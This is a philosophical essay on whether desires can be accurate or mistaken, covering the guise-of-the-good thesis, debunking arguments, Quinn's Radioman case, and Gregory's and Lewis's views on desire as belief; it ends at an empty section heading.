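# Desire as an appearance of the good: accuracy, debunking and the preferences of trained AI

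## What it would mean for a desire to be accurate or mistaken

A desire is the state of mind a person is in when she wants something, such as a cup of tea, news of an old friend or an end to a war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) illustrates the familiar effects of desire with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make some, or feel the urge to if she can't. She finds the thought of tea pleasant, her mind keeps going back to it, and tea strikes her as a good idea. Philosophers more or less agree on this list, but they disagree about which item is the desire itself and which items only usually accompany it.

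On most accounts, wanting tea is being disposed to get tea. An older tradition holds that wanting tea is a matter of tea's seeming good. The choice between these views bears on whether a desire can be mistaken in the way that a belief that a shop is open is mistaken when the shop is shut. If desires can be mistaken like that, their history might matter too, because a person could discover that her desire came from something with no connection to whether its object is good.

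### Content and accuracy

The content of a state of mind is what it conveys to the person who is in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares this to the contents of a newspaper, which are what readers learn from its stories, as opposed to the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it. When someone sees a red fish in front of her, the content of her experience is that there is a red fish in front of her. The experience's accuracy condition is what the world must be like for that content to be correct: there must be a fish, it must be red, and it must be in front of her. If she is unknowingly looking into a mirror and the fish is behind her, her experience is inaccurate even if her eyesight is good.

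Beliefs work the same way. The belief that dogs are loyal is true if dogs are loyal and false if they aren't. On the usual view, desires are different. The content of Nora's desire, that she has tea, is false at the moment, but nobody would tell her that she had made an error. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, explain that beliefs ought to fit the world, so a belief should change when the two don't match. The world ought to fit our desires, so it would be a mistake to drop a desire merely because it is frustrated. A frustrated desire is therefore unsatisfied, but not false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire may have a content that one can assess for accuracy, but one cannot assess the desire itself in this way.

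Someone who thinks that desires can be mistaken can accept all of this, but she needs a second thing for a desire to be right or wrong about. Suppose that when Nora wants tea, it seems to her that having tea would be good. Her desire is satisfied if she gets the tea, and accurate if it would be good for her to have it. A man who longs for a promotion that has nothing good about it, and gets it, has a satisfied but inaccurate desire. A prisoner who wants to see her children and never does has an accurate desire that goes unsatisfied.

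Everyone accepts that desires can also be mistaken in an everyday sense, but this doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. Francesco Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* gives the example of a man with tired eyes who goes to the medicine cabinet for eye drops and may pick up an irritating saline solution by mistake. In a sense he wanted the wrong thing, but his error lies in what he believed about the bottle, not in his wish to rest his eyes. The dispute is about whether that underlying wish could still be mistaken if he had every fact about bottles, means and consequences right.

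### The old formula of the schools

An old doctrine, the guise of the good, suggests that a desire can be accurate or mistaken. It holds that whatever anyone desires, she desires as good in some respect. Orsi's survey treats "good" as a stand-in for more specific ideas such as the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful and the lesser evil. It doesn't mean *morally* good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that psychopaths are no counterexample, since they may well pursue what they take to be good without caring whether it is morally good. It doesn't mean good on balance either. To want a third glass of wine, a person only has to see something good in it, such as the taste.

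Versions of the thesis go back to Plato and Aristotle, and it was central to medieval thinking about desire. Its best-known wording is in Latin: *nihil appetimus nisi sub ratione boni; nihil aversamur nisi sub ratione mali*. Louden (2021), in *Kant and the "Old formula of the schools"*, translates the first half as "We desire nothing except under the guise of the good"; the second half is the matching claim about avoidance and the bad. Kant quotes the Latin in *The Critique of Practical Reason* and calls it the "old formula of the schools", meaning the medieval schools. People often cite Thomas Aquinas for the slogan, but Graham Oddie, in his chapter in Lauria and Deonna's volume, reports that the wording Kant quotes does not seem to be anywhere in Aquinas. Aquinas did write something close in the *Summa contra gentiles*: *nihil desiderat appetitus nisi sub ratione boni*, or roughly, appetite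 desires nothing except under the aspect of good.

Kant raised the formula largely to criticize it. One of his complaints was that the Latin *bonum* covers two things for which German has separate words, a person's well-being (*das Wohl*) and the good as reason judges it (*das Gute*). He thought the formula very doubtful as a claim about well-being, but certain as a claim about what we desire under the direction of reason. Louden argues that Kant never supported the formula wholeheartedly, though most commentators have counted him among its supporters.

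Kant's other complaint, made in a footnote, matters more for accuracy. He noticed that the phrase *sub ratione boni* can mean either that we desire a thing because we represent it as good, or that we represent it as good because we desire it. On the second reading, "good" becomes little more than a label for whatever people happen to want. Tenenbaum finds this version in Hobbes and calls it trivial. It is hard to see how a desire could ever be mistaken on this reading, since if Nora's wanting tea is all it takes to make tea good, her desire for it can't be inaccurate.

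So anyone who thinks desires can be mistaken needs Kant's other reading of the formula, on which a thing's goodness is at least partly independent of our wanting it. That reading is easier to dispute, since people do seem to want things they think aren't good. Critics have therefore dismissed the formula as trivial on one reading and false on the other. *Appearances of the Good* (Tenenbaum 2007) defends it as both significant and exactly right.

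The independent reading does not require that anything really is good. Oddie says explicitly that his theory is compatible with nihilism about value, the view that nothing is good or bad. If the nihilists are right, desires still present things as good, but all of them are inaccurate.

### Three accounts of what a desire is

"Seeing something as good" is vague, and a lot depends on what kind of state it is supposed to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the main accounts. On one, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about; on another, it is to believe that the thing is good; on a third, it is for the thing to *appear* good. Other accounts are based on pleasure, attention or learning from reward. The belief account also has a version about reasons. As McCormack (2023) describes Alex Gregory's view, a desire to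 do something consists in a belief that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that really counts in favour of doing it.

On the disposition account, the most widely held of the three, a desire can't be accurate or mistaken if it is a *bare* disposition, meaning one that tends to bring something about but doesn't present anything as being any way at all. A sugar cube's disposition to dissolve in water is an example. But being a disposition doesn't by itself rule out accuracy. Some philosophers think that a perceptual experience is a disposition to form beliefs, and an experience of that sort could take its accuracy conditions from those beliefs.

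On the belief account, by contrast, a desire can clearly be mistaken, because it is a belief and beliefs are true or false.

A straight stick half under water shows the difference between belief and appearance. It looks bent even to someone who has just pulled it out and put it back, and who doesn't believe it is bent. The content of the appearance, that the stick is bent, is false, but she has made no mistake because she never accepted it. Philosophers of desire often use the Müller-Lyer illusion to make the same point. In it, two equal lines have differently angled arrowheads at their ends, and one keeps looking longer even after the viewer has measured both. Oddie observes that one can also believe something is good without its appearing so, by taking the word of a trusted critic.

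Oddie mentions that a person may know intoxication is distorting how good things look to her. To a drunk man at two in the morning, phoning his ex-wife may seem a wonderful idea, even though he knows that this sort of idea seems wonderful to him when he is drunk. If his desire is a belief that the call would be good, he seems to contradict himself. If it is an appearance, he is like the person who knows the stick is straight but still sees it as bent.

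That is one point in favour of appearances, but it doesn't refute the belief account. Its defenders can reply that the man believes there is *something* to be said for the call and much more to be said against it, which is no contradiction. Gregory also argues against appearances in *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* He starts from a classic argument for the guise of the good: desires can make actions rational, and it is hard to see how they could if they didn't represent their objects favourably. Many philosophers have concluded from this that desires are appearances of the good. Gregory argues that beliefs, not appearances, explain how desires make actions rational.

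The appearance account has its own weakness, because it assumes that appearances can be accurate or inaccurate, which some philosophers of perception deny. They think the bent look of a stick in water is just the result of seeing a stick in water, and that error arises only when somebody forms a belief. Something can also mislead without being inaccurate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car in the driveway can mislead someone into thinking that her neighbour is at home, but the car isn't inaccurate. Similarly, a desire that leads a man to something worthless may have misled him only as the car did, without misrepresenting anything.

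Most people have the intuition that if a red fish looks blue, the experience itself is inaccurate, whatever anyone goes on to believe. The corresponding intuition about desire seems much weaker, so those who think desires are appearances of the good have to argue that a desire can itself be inaccurate.

### What a debunking argument needs

Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds a common structure in debunking arguments on subjects from colour to religion. Each moves from a premise about what does or doesn't explain why we are in some mental state to the conclusion that the state is not well supported. The most discussed examples concern evolution and ethics. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, gives the crude version: you believe what you do because you evolved to, so you aren't justified in believing it.

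As it stands, that is a bad inference. Evolution shaped our eyes as well, and nobody concludes that we can't see. The argument needs a further premise connecting the cause, or rather failing to connect it, with the truth. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A person is in a state that represents things as being a certain way, and some cause explains why she is in it.
2. That cause has no suitable connection with whether things really are that way.
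3. So, once she learns this, the state gives her no support for taking things to be that way.

Philosophers disagree about what "suitable" should mean. Some ask whether the cause is reliable, others whether it would have produced the same state even if things had been otherwise. A simple case adapted from Oddie will do for now. A person looks at a rose through rose-tinted glasses, and it looks pink to her. Then she remembers the glasses, which would make a white rose look pink too. The pink look is no longer a reason to think that the rose is pink, though it may in fact be pink. The fact she has remembered is an undercutting defeater, which removes the support her evidence gave without showing that the conclusion is false.

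The argument doesn't work on a reflex, such as the kick of a patient's leg when a doctor taps the knee. Even someone who knew everything about the tendon, the nerve and the hammer couldn't fill in the second premise. The tap can't be insensitive to the truth of the kick, because the kick doesn't represent anything as being so and therefore can't be true or false.

The same goes for Nora if her desire for tea is a bare disposition to put the kettle on. Suppose she finds out that an advertising campaign gave her the desire. She may resent that, feel that the desire isn't really hers, or decide that the habit is expensive and try to break it. These complaints are reasonable, but she hasn't lost any evidence that tea is worth having, because on this account her desire was never evidence of that.

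If the desire is a belief or an appearance, the second premise can apply to it. A belief that has lost its only support should be given up. An appearance can stay exactly as it was, like the look of the stick, and no one is irrational for still having it, but Nora should stop treating it as a reason.

Kant's footnote is relevant here. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) argues that evolutionary arguments against our values presuppose objectivism, which is roughly the view that what is valuable doesn't depend on our attitudes. If tea is good for Nora simply because she wants it, then the advertisers who made her want it also made it good for her, so a debunker can't object that the advertising made her want tea whether or not it was good for her.

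The claim so far is only that if wanting something involves its seeming good, then desires can be accurate or mistaken and their origins can count against them. Dennis Stampe, Oddie and Tenenbaum think that wanting does involve this. The debate over whether they are right has mostly relied on cases, many of them invented, such as a man who can't stop switching on radios, a demon who insists on being admired, and a woman with a desire that somebody planted in her. In each case, and also for a hungry cat or a trained machine, the question is what the one who wants has, beyond a readiness to act, that could be right or wrong about the world.

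## The man who turns on radios: is a disposition to act a desire?

In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in "a strange functional state". Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music, news or any other sound, and turning on radios doesn't get him anything else he wants. Quinn stipulates that the state is nothing more than this disposition to turn on radios. Philosophers who discuss the case call the man Radioman.

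Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, assume that Radioman acts intentionally and that his beliefs affect what he does. For example, he goes into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but stays out if he thinks they are wired to explosives. Even so, Quinn couldn't see that this disposition gave Radioman any reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so had no downside for him. The disposition might help to explain causally why his hand goes to the switch, but "it does not make the act sensible".

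The case is awkward for anyone who thinks that wanting something is just being disposed to get it. On the crudest version of that account, a person desires whatever she is disposed to bring about, so a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. Defenders therefore usually say that to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Michael Smith. This version doesn't imply that the woman wants to stutter, because she has no tendency to do other things that she thinks would make her stutter. But Radioman will cross a room if he believes there is a silent radio at the other end, so on Smith's account he wants radios on just as Nora wants tea.

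Dennis Stampe had given a different counterexample in 1986. A tennis player believes that if he serves in a certain way he will double-fault, which means missing both serves and losing the point. The thought makes him nervous, and his nervousness makes him serve that way. He is now disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, although he very much wants to avoid one.

Some philosophers have a decent reply to the tennis case. They hold that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, much as a heart's function is to pump blood. The function of the player's belief isn't to make him miss, so the belief doesn't count as a desire to miss. But this reply doesn't solve the puzzle about Radioman. If the function of his state is to make him turn on radios, perhaps he counts as wanting to turn them on, but he still sees no reason to.

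### Stampe's argument from the authority of desire

Whether Radioman has a desire and whether he has a reason look like separate questions. Stampe's *The Authority of Desire* (1987) connects them. Quinn argued along similar lines, and philosophers now often treat the two as having given a single argument:

1. If a person wants something, that by itself gives her some reason to try to get it.
2. A bare disposition to bring something about gives her no reason to do so.
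3. A perception of the thing as good would give her a reason.
4. So a desire is a kind of perception, in which the thing she wants seems good.

The first step is more modest than it sounds, because the reason can be very weak and other reasons can outweigh it. The reason also depends on how things seem to the person. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin has a reason to drink from a glass he believes contains gin, even if it contains petrol. *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?*, Alex Gregory's paper on the argument, gives a more everyday example, in which a man who constantly bets on horses seems irrational until he explains that he wants to find out how bookmakers treat regular customers.

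For the second step, Gregory compares desires with a person's other dispositions. People get sleepy in the afternoon, squint in bright light, trip over things when distracted and tend to be overconfident. Nobody becomes more rational by giving in to these tendencies. If a desire were only another disposition of this kind, it would be hard to see why acting on it would make anyone more rational.

The third step relies on a comparison with ordinary perception. When a wall looks red to someone, she has a reason to believe that it is red. Stampe thought that a thing's seeming good could similarly bear on action, and concluded that "Desire is a kind of perception". The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the kind of perception he had in mind to seeing that someone looks like Mikhail Gorbachev, rather than to sensing cold or white light. Seeing such a likeness is much more complicated than seeing a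 colour, but it still isn't a belief about who the man is.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. The argument rules out bare dispositions, and perception is a better candidate, but other states might be too. Quinn himself drew a different conclusion. He wrote that to make his choice rational, he would need "the thought" that he was heading towards something good or away from something bad, which sounds more like a belief than a perception.

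Stampe had a further reason for linking desire to the appearance of the good rather than to belief. A person can consistently say that she believes something is good although it doesn't seem good to her and she doesn't want it. But Stampe thought she would contradict herself if she said that she wanted it although it didn't seem good to her. Anyone who thinks that Radioman wants the radios on will deny this, so Stampe's claim can't settle the dispute about him.

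### Would it help if radios seemed good to him?

Döring and Eker (2017), in *Desires without Guises*, suggest giving Radioman the appearance of the good that he is supposed to lack. Now, each time he passes a silent radio, it strikes him that having it on would be good for its own sake. They find him no less bizarre than before. If anything, we now also have to explain why that would seem good to anybody. Making him *believe* that it is good doesn't help either.

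They conclude that Quinn's readers have confused having a strange goal with having no goal. Turning on radios is a very strange thing to want for its own sake, unlike health or freedom from pain, but Radioman may still be pursuing it as a goal.

They are surely right that the added appearance doesn't make him normal, but it isn't clear that Stampe needed it to. If a white wall looks tartan to someone, her experience is peculiar, but it gives her some reason to think the wall is tartan as long as she has no cause to distrust it. Similarly, a peculiar appearance of goodness might give Radioman a reason even though nobody else can see the attraction.

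Smithies and Weiss illustrate the difference by having the original Radioman ask himself why he keeps turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening to anything, he doesn't enjoy turning them on, and nobody benefits. He can add only that he has noticed himself doing it a lot, which gives him no reason to do it. If he felt attracted to the idea of a radio being on, he would at least have an answer, though perhaps not one that would persuade other people.

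Smithies and Weiss accept this even for Donald Davidson's example of a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. They think the man does have a reason to drink it, but that the prospect of being sick heavily outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy takes the opposite view that if doing something is silly, wanting to do it doesn't make it any less silly. They disagree about the first step of Stampe's argument, so someone who sides with Dancy doesn't need to consider the rest.

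### Desires, urges and plans

Döring and Eker also offer an explanation of why Radioman seems to have no reason to turn on radios. They point out that Quinn says so little about him that readers fill in the picture. They may imagine a man who runs from one radio to the next because of a mechanical urge, which keeps interfering with what he is trying to do. He may feel that his movements happen to him and aren't really his own. Unsurprisingly, an urge like this doesn't make his behaviour rational, but that is because it is compulsive, and it doesn't show that desires have to involve evaluation.

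On their view, a lasting desire is made up of many dispositions. A readiness to do whatever one believes will get the thing is one of them, but it isn't enough by itself. A lasting desire plausibly also includes tendencies to form long-term intentions to get the thing, to fit those intentions into one's other plans, and to adopt general policies about what to do in certain situations. People don't treat urges this way. A man with an urge to bite his nails may take it into account in his plans, for example by painting his nails with something bitter, but he doesn't plan to act on it.

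We can easily imagine a Radioman who fits the profile. He carries spare batteries, walks to work past the electrical shop, and has turned down a cheap holiday because the cottage had no radio. He no longer seems to be acting on a mere reflex. According to Döring and Eker, he wants radios to be on, and this desire explains what he does, whether or not he sees anything good in it.

They also describe a case in which they think someone desires something that doesn't seem good to her. Pauline, a devoted film-goer, badly wants to see a new French film. The director is unknown, the critics are split, and she has recently sat through several French films that she thought were dreadful. If this one is bad, she will regard seeing it as a waste of time, and learning that it is bad won't console her. So when she thinks about going, it doesn't seem good or bad to her.

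The case isn't decisive, because the guise of the good requires only that Pauline see *something* good in going, and the chance of a masterpiece looks like something good. Döring and Eker can answer that she also sees the chance of a fiasco, and has no idea which is more likely. But that seems to show only that she hasn't decided whether going would be good on balance. If the chance of a masterpiece didn't appeal to her at all, it would be hard to understand why she was so keen to go.

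A harder question for Döring and Eker is how a larger set of dispositions can give Radioman a reason to turn on radios if a single one can't. It is puzzling that he should acquire a reason by also tending to buy batteries. Plans do come with rational requirements. If he has decided to turn on every radio in the building, he would be inconsistent to refuse to go upstairs. But that requirement depends on his already having the plan, and he could still wonder what the plan was for.

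Much depends on what makes an action rational. Döring and Eker require only that we can understand it as the pursuit of a goal. They think that if we know a person's goal, we already know what she saw as the point of her action. Quinn thought a person could be set on a course of action and still see no point in it. The two sides really disagree about the Radioman with the batteries, and people's intuitions about him are probably less firm than those about the man with the urge.

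### Appearances that a person doesn't accept

Döring and Eker's other objection concerns desires that survive a person's better judgment. T. M. Scanlon gives the example of someone who still wants a new computer after concluding that she has no reason to buy one. Those who think desires are appearances can easily explain this, since the computer may still seem worth having, just as the stick still looks bent. But Döring and Eker ask how its merely seeming so can justify buying it if she doesn't accept that it is worth having. An evaluation she doesn't endorse seems no more able to justify the purchase than a disposition is.

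Gregory gives the example of someone who has measured the two Müller-Lyer lines and must decide whether to bet that one is longer. It would be irrational for her to go by how the lines look. Decision theory, the standard formal theory of rational choice, likewise considers what a person believes and wants, but doesn't separately consider how things appear to her.

In *Desire, Mental Force and Desirous Experience*, Friedrich (2017) replies that Döring and Eker have confused two standards. Philosophers on his side claim only that a desire makes acting on it *minimally* rational, meaning that the action had something in its favor from the person's point of view. The woman who buys the computer against her better judgment may be acting irrationally overall, but unlike the original Radioman, she can say what drew her to it.

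That seems a fair answer about the computer, but not about the bet. The look of the measured lines gives no reason at all to bet, not even a weak one that stronger reasons outweigh. Someone who thinks desires are appearances should accept this and say that an appearance gives a reason only while nothing undercuts it. Ordinary perception works like that too, as with the rose seen through pink glasses. It follows that wanting something doesn't guarantee having even a slight reason to pursue it, so the first step of Stampe's argument needs a qualification. Anyone who thinks that a desire can lose its support when its owner learns where it came from can easily accept this, because their view requires that desires can stop giving reasons in this way.

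Gregory has other objections that this doesn't answer. One is that perceptions give us reasons for belief rather than action. When a wall looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red. If desires were perceptions of the good, wanting to see a film should be a reason to believe the film is good, but "because I want to see it" is a poor answer to someone who asks why you think it's good. We would also still need to explain why desires bear so directly on what to do.

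He also points out that desires respond to reasoning in a way that perceptions don't. A person who is wondering whether to go to Tonga this summer can look into it, think it over, and end up wanting to go, but no amount of thinking will change the colour a wall appears to be. A warning about snakes may make the vines look more snake-like, but this isn't a response to reasoning, since telling someone that there are *no* snakes might have the same effect.

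Gregory's last objection is that desires can be irrational, whereas perceptions can't. Suppose someone prefers going to a conference by train to going by plane, going by plane to staying at home, and staying at home to going by train. Her preferences are circular, which most people would consider irrational. If line A looked longer to her than line B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, she would be experiencing an illusion, but she wouldn't be irrational.

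These objections are strongest against desires for means, such as wanting a train ticket to get to a conference. One reply is that only desires for things wanted for their own sake are appearances. Gregory thinks this reply splits desire into two kinds of state and leaves unexplained why it is rational to act on desires for means. He thinks the argument that began with Radioman supports the claim that desires are like beliefs rather than appearances. He offers this as a conclusion about which version of the guise of the good to hold, not as a proof that any version is true.

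### Replacing a desire with a coin

In *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, Archer is willing to suppose that desires present things as good, but denies that they give reasons the way perceptions do. He tests this by seeing what can take their place.

Someone who looks out of her office window and sees rain has a reason to believe that it is raining. If she were in a room with no windows and settled the question with "eeny, meeny, miny, moe", the rhyme might well land on rain, but it would give her no reason to believe that it is raining.

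Archer thinks she *can* make such a swap with desires. A man sitting under a tree notices a small branch about to fall within his reach. Nothing depends on whether he catches it. He isn't being irrational if he decides to catch it only because he wants to, or if he has no such desire and flips a coin instead. Archer concludes that the desire wasn't supporting his decision as a perception supports a belief.

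An obvious reply is that the man flips the coin only because he already wants to do one thing or the other. Archer answers with another example, in which a woman looks through a window behind a thin curtain. She can see that it is raining, snowing or raining ice, but can't tell which. She isn't entitled to pick snow using a nursery rhyme and then believe that it is snowing. If wanting to do one thing or another could justify doing a particular one of them, desires would again differ from perceptions.

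Gregory replies that Archer has put the "or" in the wrong place. Someone who wants to cook lasagne or stroganoff thinks that she has a reason to cook one or the other, and that either will do. She doesn't think that she either has a reason to cook lasagne or has a reason to cook stroganoff. Gregory is defending the view that desires are beliefs, but his reply seems to work just as well if they are appearances. On that view, having one of the two for dinner seems good to her.

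The falling branch example also can't detect a weak reason, because nothing counts against catching the branch, so the man may catch it whether or not anything counts in favor. Suppose instead that the branch has thorns. If he would love to catch it, it may make sense for him to put up with a scratch. If he doesn't care either way and his coin has come up heads, he should let it fall. So desires do seem to give reasons that coins don't, as Stampe's first step requires. But the thorns don't show that desires do this by being like perceptions, and Archer's doubts about that are harder to dismiss.

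### Evaluation without perception

Friedrich agrees with Quinn that a disposition isn't an evaluation, since a person can be drawn to swear without seeing any good in it. But he doesn't think that desires are perceptions either. Suppose a woman wants there to be flowers on her grave, and their being there would be neither good nor bad. If she *believed* it was good, her belief would be false, and if she perceived it as good, she would be under an illusion. Friedrich sees nothing wrong with her simply wanting it, and if asked to defend herself, she can just say that this is what she wants.

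Friedrich proposes that a desire is evaluative because of the way it presents its object, which he calls its mental force. Saying that Sam smokes habitually and ordering Sam to smoke habitually involve the same person and habit, but they differ in force. He thinks that someone who wants something experiences it as having to come about. He calls this a "felt need", and his example is Rachel in the Bible, who cries "Give me children" or else she will die. She isn't reporting that children would be good. Friedrich holds that a felt need can't be true or false, but that it is enough to make acting on a desire minimally rational.

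If he is right, desires do more than push us to act, but they can't be mistaken in the way Stampe's view allows. The flowers example doesn't quite establish this. Someone to whom a stick looks bent can also shrug and say that this is how it looks, but the appearance is still inaccurate. Many people would also say that being remembered is good, in which case the desire for flowers may be accurate.

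### Three candidates

When an agent seems to want something, then, it may have any of the following.

- **A bare disposition.** The agent tends to bring the thing about, and its beliefs may help to steer it. Quinn's original Radioman has this and nothing else.
- **A rich dispositional profile.** The agent also tends to form intentions, make plans and adopt policies with the thing as their goal. The Radioman who carries batteries has this.
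- **An evaluative seeming.** The thing is present to the agent as good, whether or not the agent judges that it is.

A desire can be accurate or inaccurate only if it involves an evaluative seeming, and Friedrich's felt need suggests that even some evaluative states may not be enough. A person with a rich profile can be wrong about how to find radios, and her plans can conflict, but on this account her basic wish to have radios on doesn't represent anything as being the case.

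Nora probably has all three when she wants tea, which is one reason it is hard to say which of them is the desire. Galen Strawson tried to separate feeling from action by imagining the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground who care intensely about the weather but can't do anything, even in their heads. Strawson thinks they have desires, but Döring and Eker think they have only wishes, because the Watchers know that nothing they could do would help. Döring and Eker add that even a Weather Watcher may have dispositions to act that she can never exercise. One who longs for snow would picture a snow shower if she were able to and thought that it would bring one on.

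What an agent does is good evidence about only some of these differences. Someone who followed Radioman for a month could find out whether he plans to turn on radios or keeps having to plan around the urge. It would be much harder to tell from watching him whether a playing radio seems good to him, since a man to whom it didn't seem good might have the same plans and do all the same things.

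## Wanting what one judges to be bad

In an example from his own life, Scanlon still wants a new computer even though he judges that he has no reason to buy one. Every Tuesday he looks eagerly through the computer advertisements in the *New York Times*, and he keeps thinking of features that would make a new model worth having. A desire like this is *recalcitrant*, meaning it persists even though the person who has it judges its object not worth pursuing.

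The case is compatible with the view that desires are appearances of the good, since an appearance can persist despite a contrary judgement. It is harder to explain if desires are beliefs, because Scanlon would then believe both that he has a reason to buy a computer and that he has none. People do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but what Scanlon describes sounds more like temptation.

### Gregory's defence of the belief view

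Gregory (2017) says in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that the belief view can handle cases like this. On his view, if he wants to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, that desire is his belief that he has a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun.

One attraction of this theory is that it reconciles three plausible claims that seem to conflict: moral judgements are beliefs, they can move us to act, and only desires can move us to act. All three can be true if some beliefs are desires.

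Gregory argues that a desire can be a belief even though the two seem to have opposite directions of fit, because a single state can have both directions if they concern different things. If Nora wants to drink tea, her desire ought to fit the facts about whether she has a reason to drink it, and the world ought to fit her desire by her drinking some. He also distinguishes the feeling of hunger, which nobody can reason away, from the desire to eat, which a person on a religious fast may lack however hungry she feels.

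Gregory thinks Scanlon misdescribes his own attitude to buying a new computer in two ways. Scanlon understates his reasons, since a new machine would be faster and more fun, and he would presumably accept one if it were free and no trouble. He also overstates his desire by confusing its strength with how often it comes to mind. Gregory wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants a bacon sandwich, but he thinks about bacon sandwiches far more often. On Gregory's account, Scanlon believes he has a weak reason to buy a computer, and so has a weak desire to buy one that is hard to ignore.

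That description is convincing for the computer case but works less well for an example from Gary Watson. A mother, worn out by her baby's crying, is bathing the child and for a moment wants to drown it. The thought disturbs her even as she has it. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (Hawkins 2008) considers how a defender of the belief view might describe her. Perhaps she believes both that drowning the baby would be good all things considered and that it would be bad, but that makes her irrational when she is only tempted. Perhaps she believes only that the relief would be good. Hawkins objects that this changes what the mother wants, because someone could long for the crying to stop without being tempted to drown the child.

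Gregory has another option, which he uses for a heroin addict who craves the drug strongly but thinks she has very little reason to take it. He suggests that she may have a weak desire that moves her more than it should, or that what moves her is partly a primitive drive and not a desire. He could say that the mother has such a drive too. But Gregory's drives are motives that don't respond to what a person thinks she has reason to do. If we count a desire as a drive whenever it persists against its owner's judgement, no such desire could be evidence against his theory.

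Other people judge something worth doing but don't seem to want to do it. Gregory's example is Sally, who knows she has very good reasons to give up smoking but carries on. He says she does want to give up, as she would tell anyone who asked, but the desire doesn't motivate her enough. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. This seems right about Sally. He says the same about people with depression, which is less clearly right. A depressed man may agree that seeing his friends would be good for him and sincerely deny that he wants to. Someone who thinks desires are appearances can take him at his word, because the man may believe that seeing his friends would be good without it seeming good to him.

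Bramble proposes a compromise in *Evaluative Beliefs First*. He holds that the only thing each of us desires for its own sake is that things go better rather than worse. Every other desire combines this one with a belief that some particular thing would be good in some way. This means that no desire is simply a belief, but it doesn't make Watson's mother any easier to describe, because her desire would still include a belief that there was something good about drowning her child.

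### Lewis's argument from decision theory

David Lewis attacked the link between desire and belief in another way, using the mathematics of rational choice. *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) opens with a philosophy department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend, and Meane is thoroughly unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good. David Hume held that only desires move us, and a critic of his will say that here a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. You feel enthusiastic about having Neiss as a colleague and not about hiring the best candidate, but you want both.

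He then considers a critic who claims that beliefs about the good and desires necessarily go together. He takes this critic to hold that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she is confident that it would be good:

V(A) = C(A°)

Here V(A) is how much she values A's being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A° (Lewis says "A-halo") is the proposition that A would be good, and C(A°) is her confidence in it. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), set out the simplest form of his argument:

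1. The equation holds for a rational person both before and after she learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A. (They call this assumption Invariance.)
3. So learning that A is true can't change her confidence that A is good.
4. But even if this is so to begin with, ordinary evidence can make it false.

To see how the last step works, suppose a woman gives a probability of one half to the claim that it will snow tomorrow and, independently, one half to the claim that snow would be good. There are four combinations, each with a probability of one quarter. A friend who knows the answers tells her that at least one of the two claims is true. That rules out one combination and leaves three equally likely ones. Snow is good in two of them, so her confidence that it would be good rises to two thirds, and her desire for it must rise to two thirds as well.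 But it snows in only two of the three combinations, and snow is good in only one of those two. If she now learned that it was going to snow, her confidence that snow was good would drop to one half and her desire would have to drop with it, which Invariance forbids.

Lewis concluded that the equation is false, because if it were true, a rational person couldn't learn from evidence in the standard way. One of his critics' replies, *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991), argues that a rational person's desire should match how good she *expects* the thing to be, and that this is consistent with decision theory. On this view, a small chance of something wonderful can be more worth wanting than the certainty of something mildly pleasant.

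Bradley and Stefánsson deny Invariance. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, a proposition's value is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be, and something one already knows isn't news. They find that the equation still fails if things can only be good or not good. A version with many degrees of goodness survives, as long as the propositions about value don't have fixed contents.

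Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, also escape the result by letting the proposition expressed by "A is good" depend on a person's state of mind. When her confidence changes, the proposition can change too, which keeps the equation true. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. He saw no reason to think that a proposition picked anew to suit each state of mind would be the proposition that A is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit reply that an opponent of Hume doesn't need goodness to be objective. But someone who thinks that desires can be mistaken needs a standard that doesn't simply change to match them.

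Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, finds the mistake elsewhere. He argues that if the equation is true, a person's confidence that A is good must equal her confidence that something good is the case *given* A. Whether it snows and whether snow is good then can't vary independently. They did in the example, so Lewis has assumed something his opponent must deny. Campbell admits that Lewis had a separate argument that no proposition could behave this way, but thinks that argument is controversial.

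It isn't clear how much of this affects Gregory, who sets Lewis's objection aside. Bradley and Stefánsson stress that Lewis's equation describes what rationality requires, not what desires are. Ordinary people don't satisfy it, since their desires are sometimes confused. Gregory also seems to tie the strength of a desire to how strong the person thinks her reason is, not to how confident she is that she has one. That sounds more like Broome's proposal than the thesis Lewis refuted.

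The argument doesn't apply to appearances, because they aren't degrees of confidence. A stick that looks bent doesn't look any less bent as evidence mounts that it is straight, and no rule for revising beliefs requires it to. Similarly, if desires are appearances, a person can want something badly while being nearly certain that it isn't good, so there is no equation between desire and belief for new evidence to upset. Graham Oddie suggests that an *ideal* person's desires would match her beliefs about the good. If Lewis is right, such a person couldn't also be fully rational. That is a problem for the ideal, but it doesn't settle what a desire is.

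### Tenenbaum's theory

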